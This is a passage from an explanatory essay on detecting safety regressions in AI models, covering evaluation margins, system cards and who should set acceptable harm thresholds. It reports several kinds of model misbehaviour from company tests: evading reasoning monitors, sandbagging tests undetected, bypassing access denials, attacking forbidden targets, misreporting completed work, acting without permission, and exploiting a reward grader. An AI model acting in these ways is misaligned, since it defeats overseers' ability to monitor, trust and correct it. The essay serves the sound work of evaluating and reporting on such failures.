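The intervals treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, so a paired analysis would usually narrow them a little.

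The loss in the last row is far beyond its margin, and the policy never trained on the measure used to find it. The grader that supplied the reward also measured both gains, so if the policy learned to exploit that grader, the real gains are smaller than 15 points. The total of +0.075 therefore combines a well-measured loss with gains that may be partly false.

Organization showed no change, but it hasn't passed because the interval allows for a loss of 4 points, which exceeds the 3-point margin. Narrowing the interval enough would take at least 1,800 prompts with this method. If the fault is minor, a developer might reasonably accept the uncertainty and report it.

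The report should also give the paired counts behind each change. For example, 320 answers might have gained an unsupported claim while 20 lost one. The report should include how many of those 320 answers could hurt someone, the average length of the answers, the exact version of the grader and, where privacy allows, the result for every prompt.

### What companies publish now

AI companies often release a system card with a new model, describing its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline in monitorability in its opening summary, among a list of improvements. Monitorability is how well people or programs can detect misbehavior by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring,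 it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary for general readers, gives the same information.

Most of the other safety results improved, so an equally weighted average could easily have hidden this decline.

The system card also includes some tests kept separate from training. One set measured whether the model resists attempts to get around its safety rules. An automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to make training data wrote half the prompts, and the results have 95% intervals. OpenAI built another test after training had finished, to see whether a model respects obstacles such as "access denied" messages. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around these obstacles in 64% of its attempts at the test, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

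In a third test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time. OpenAI warns that zero observed attacks doesn't prove the model would always respect such limits. After no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so zero failures in 300 trials is compatible with a rate of 1%.

Other parts of the card are harder to use for finding regressions. It describes a lower score on hateful requests that include images as "not statistically significant". That means chance could explain the fall, not that any real loss is small. For medical answers, its table gives each model's score on four versions of HealthBench, with and without an adjustment for length. GPT-6 Astra gained 4.2 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, but the table doesn't divide that score into categories, so it can't show whether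 omissions fell while invented facts rose. (The card does report fewer factual errors in a separate test, which uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported mistakes.)

The tests also change. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly, and updated some of its alignment tests. A dated log records these changes. OpenAI also retired two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Such tests can no longer measure progress, but they could still show that a later model had got worse.

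### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model performed worse in particular categories. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was better than the company's previous models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

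Greater persistence may have caused both the gains and the losses. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A more persistent model will finish more hard tasks, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI didn't accept these faults in exchange for better writing and greater capability. It had tests for the faults before release and acted on the results, unlike with the GPT-4o update that it rolled back in 2025. The case shows that reporting by category can change a decision, at least inside a company.

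Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't tell from this how large the declines were or whether anyone had set an allowable decline beforehand. The choice of baseline may also have mattered. If the predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, the comparison was demanding, because GPT-5.6 Sol had made misleading statements about its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests. In that case, GPT-6.1 Astra could have been less honest than its predecessor and still more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol.

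On November 17, OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models in the series, with a separate section on "blocker deception".

### Who should set the margins?

A margin sets how much additional harm is acceptable. If a model gives a million answers a day, a 1-percentage-point margin for unsupported claims allows up to 10,000 more answers with such claims every day.

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to prefer a generous margin, especially after seeing the results. Publishing the margins before testing would limit this bias.

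Regulators could set these margins instead. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the *Science* article with Burnell, told the Santa Fe Institute that the next step might be an approval process like the one for medical products, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires certain tests. This seems most practical for narrow uses with well-understood harms, such as drafting radiology reports. A general chatbot has too many uses for one set of margins, since a novelist may welcome inventions that would be dangerous in a hospital. For such models, it may be better to publish detailed results and let hospitals and other users set their own margins.

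Whoever sets the margins also has to choose the baseline. If each update is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the one before, five updates that each lose 1.5 points will all pass, and the model ends up 7.5 points worse. Comparing every update with the best earlier version prevents this.

### When published categories become targets

A company that publishes its rate of unsupported claims gives its staff a reason to lower it by any available means. The easiest way may be to make the model say less, as happened with Li and colleagues' image descriptions, so each published error rate needs a measure of coverage beside it.

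Staff may also move effort away from errors whose rates nobody publishes. An outside group could look for these errors by reading a random sample of answers without a checklist, and add a category when the same unlisted error keeps appearing. The group should also report older models' results in the new category so that readers can tell whether the error is new.

Keeping test prompts and graders out of training helps, but developers can still make a held-out test unreliable by using it to choose between versions. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions of a model, tests them on the same 1,000 prompts, and releases the one with the fewest unsupported claims. If the true rate is 5%, the released version will typically score about 3.7% on those prompts. It would score about 5% on a fresh set, so the published figure should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the version.
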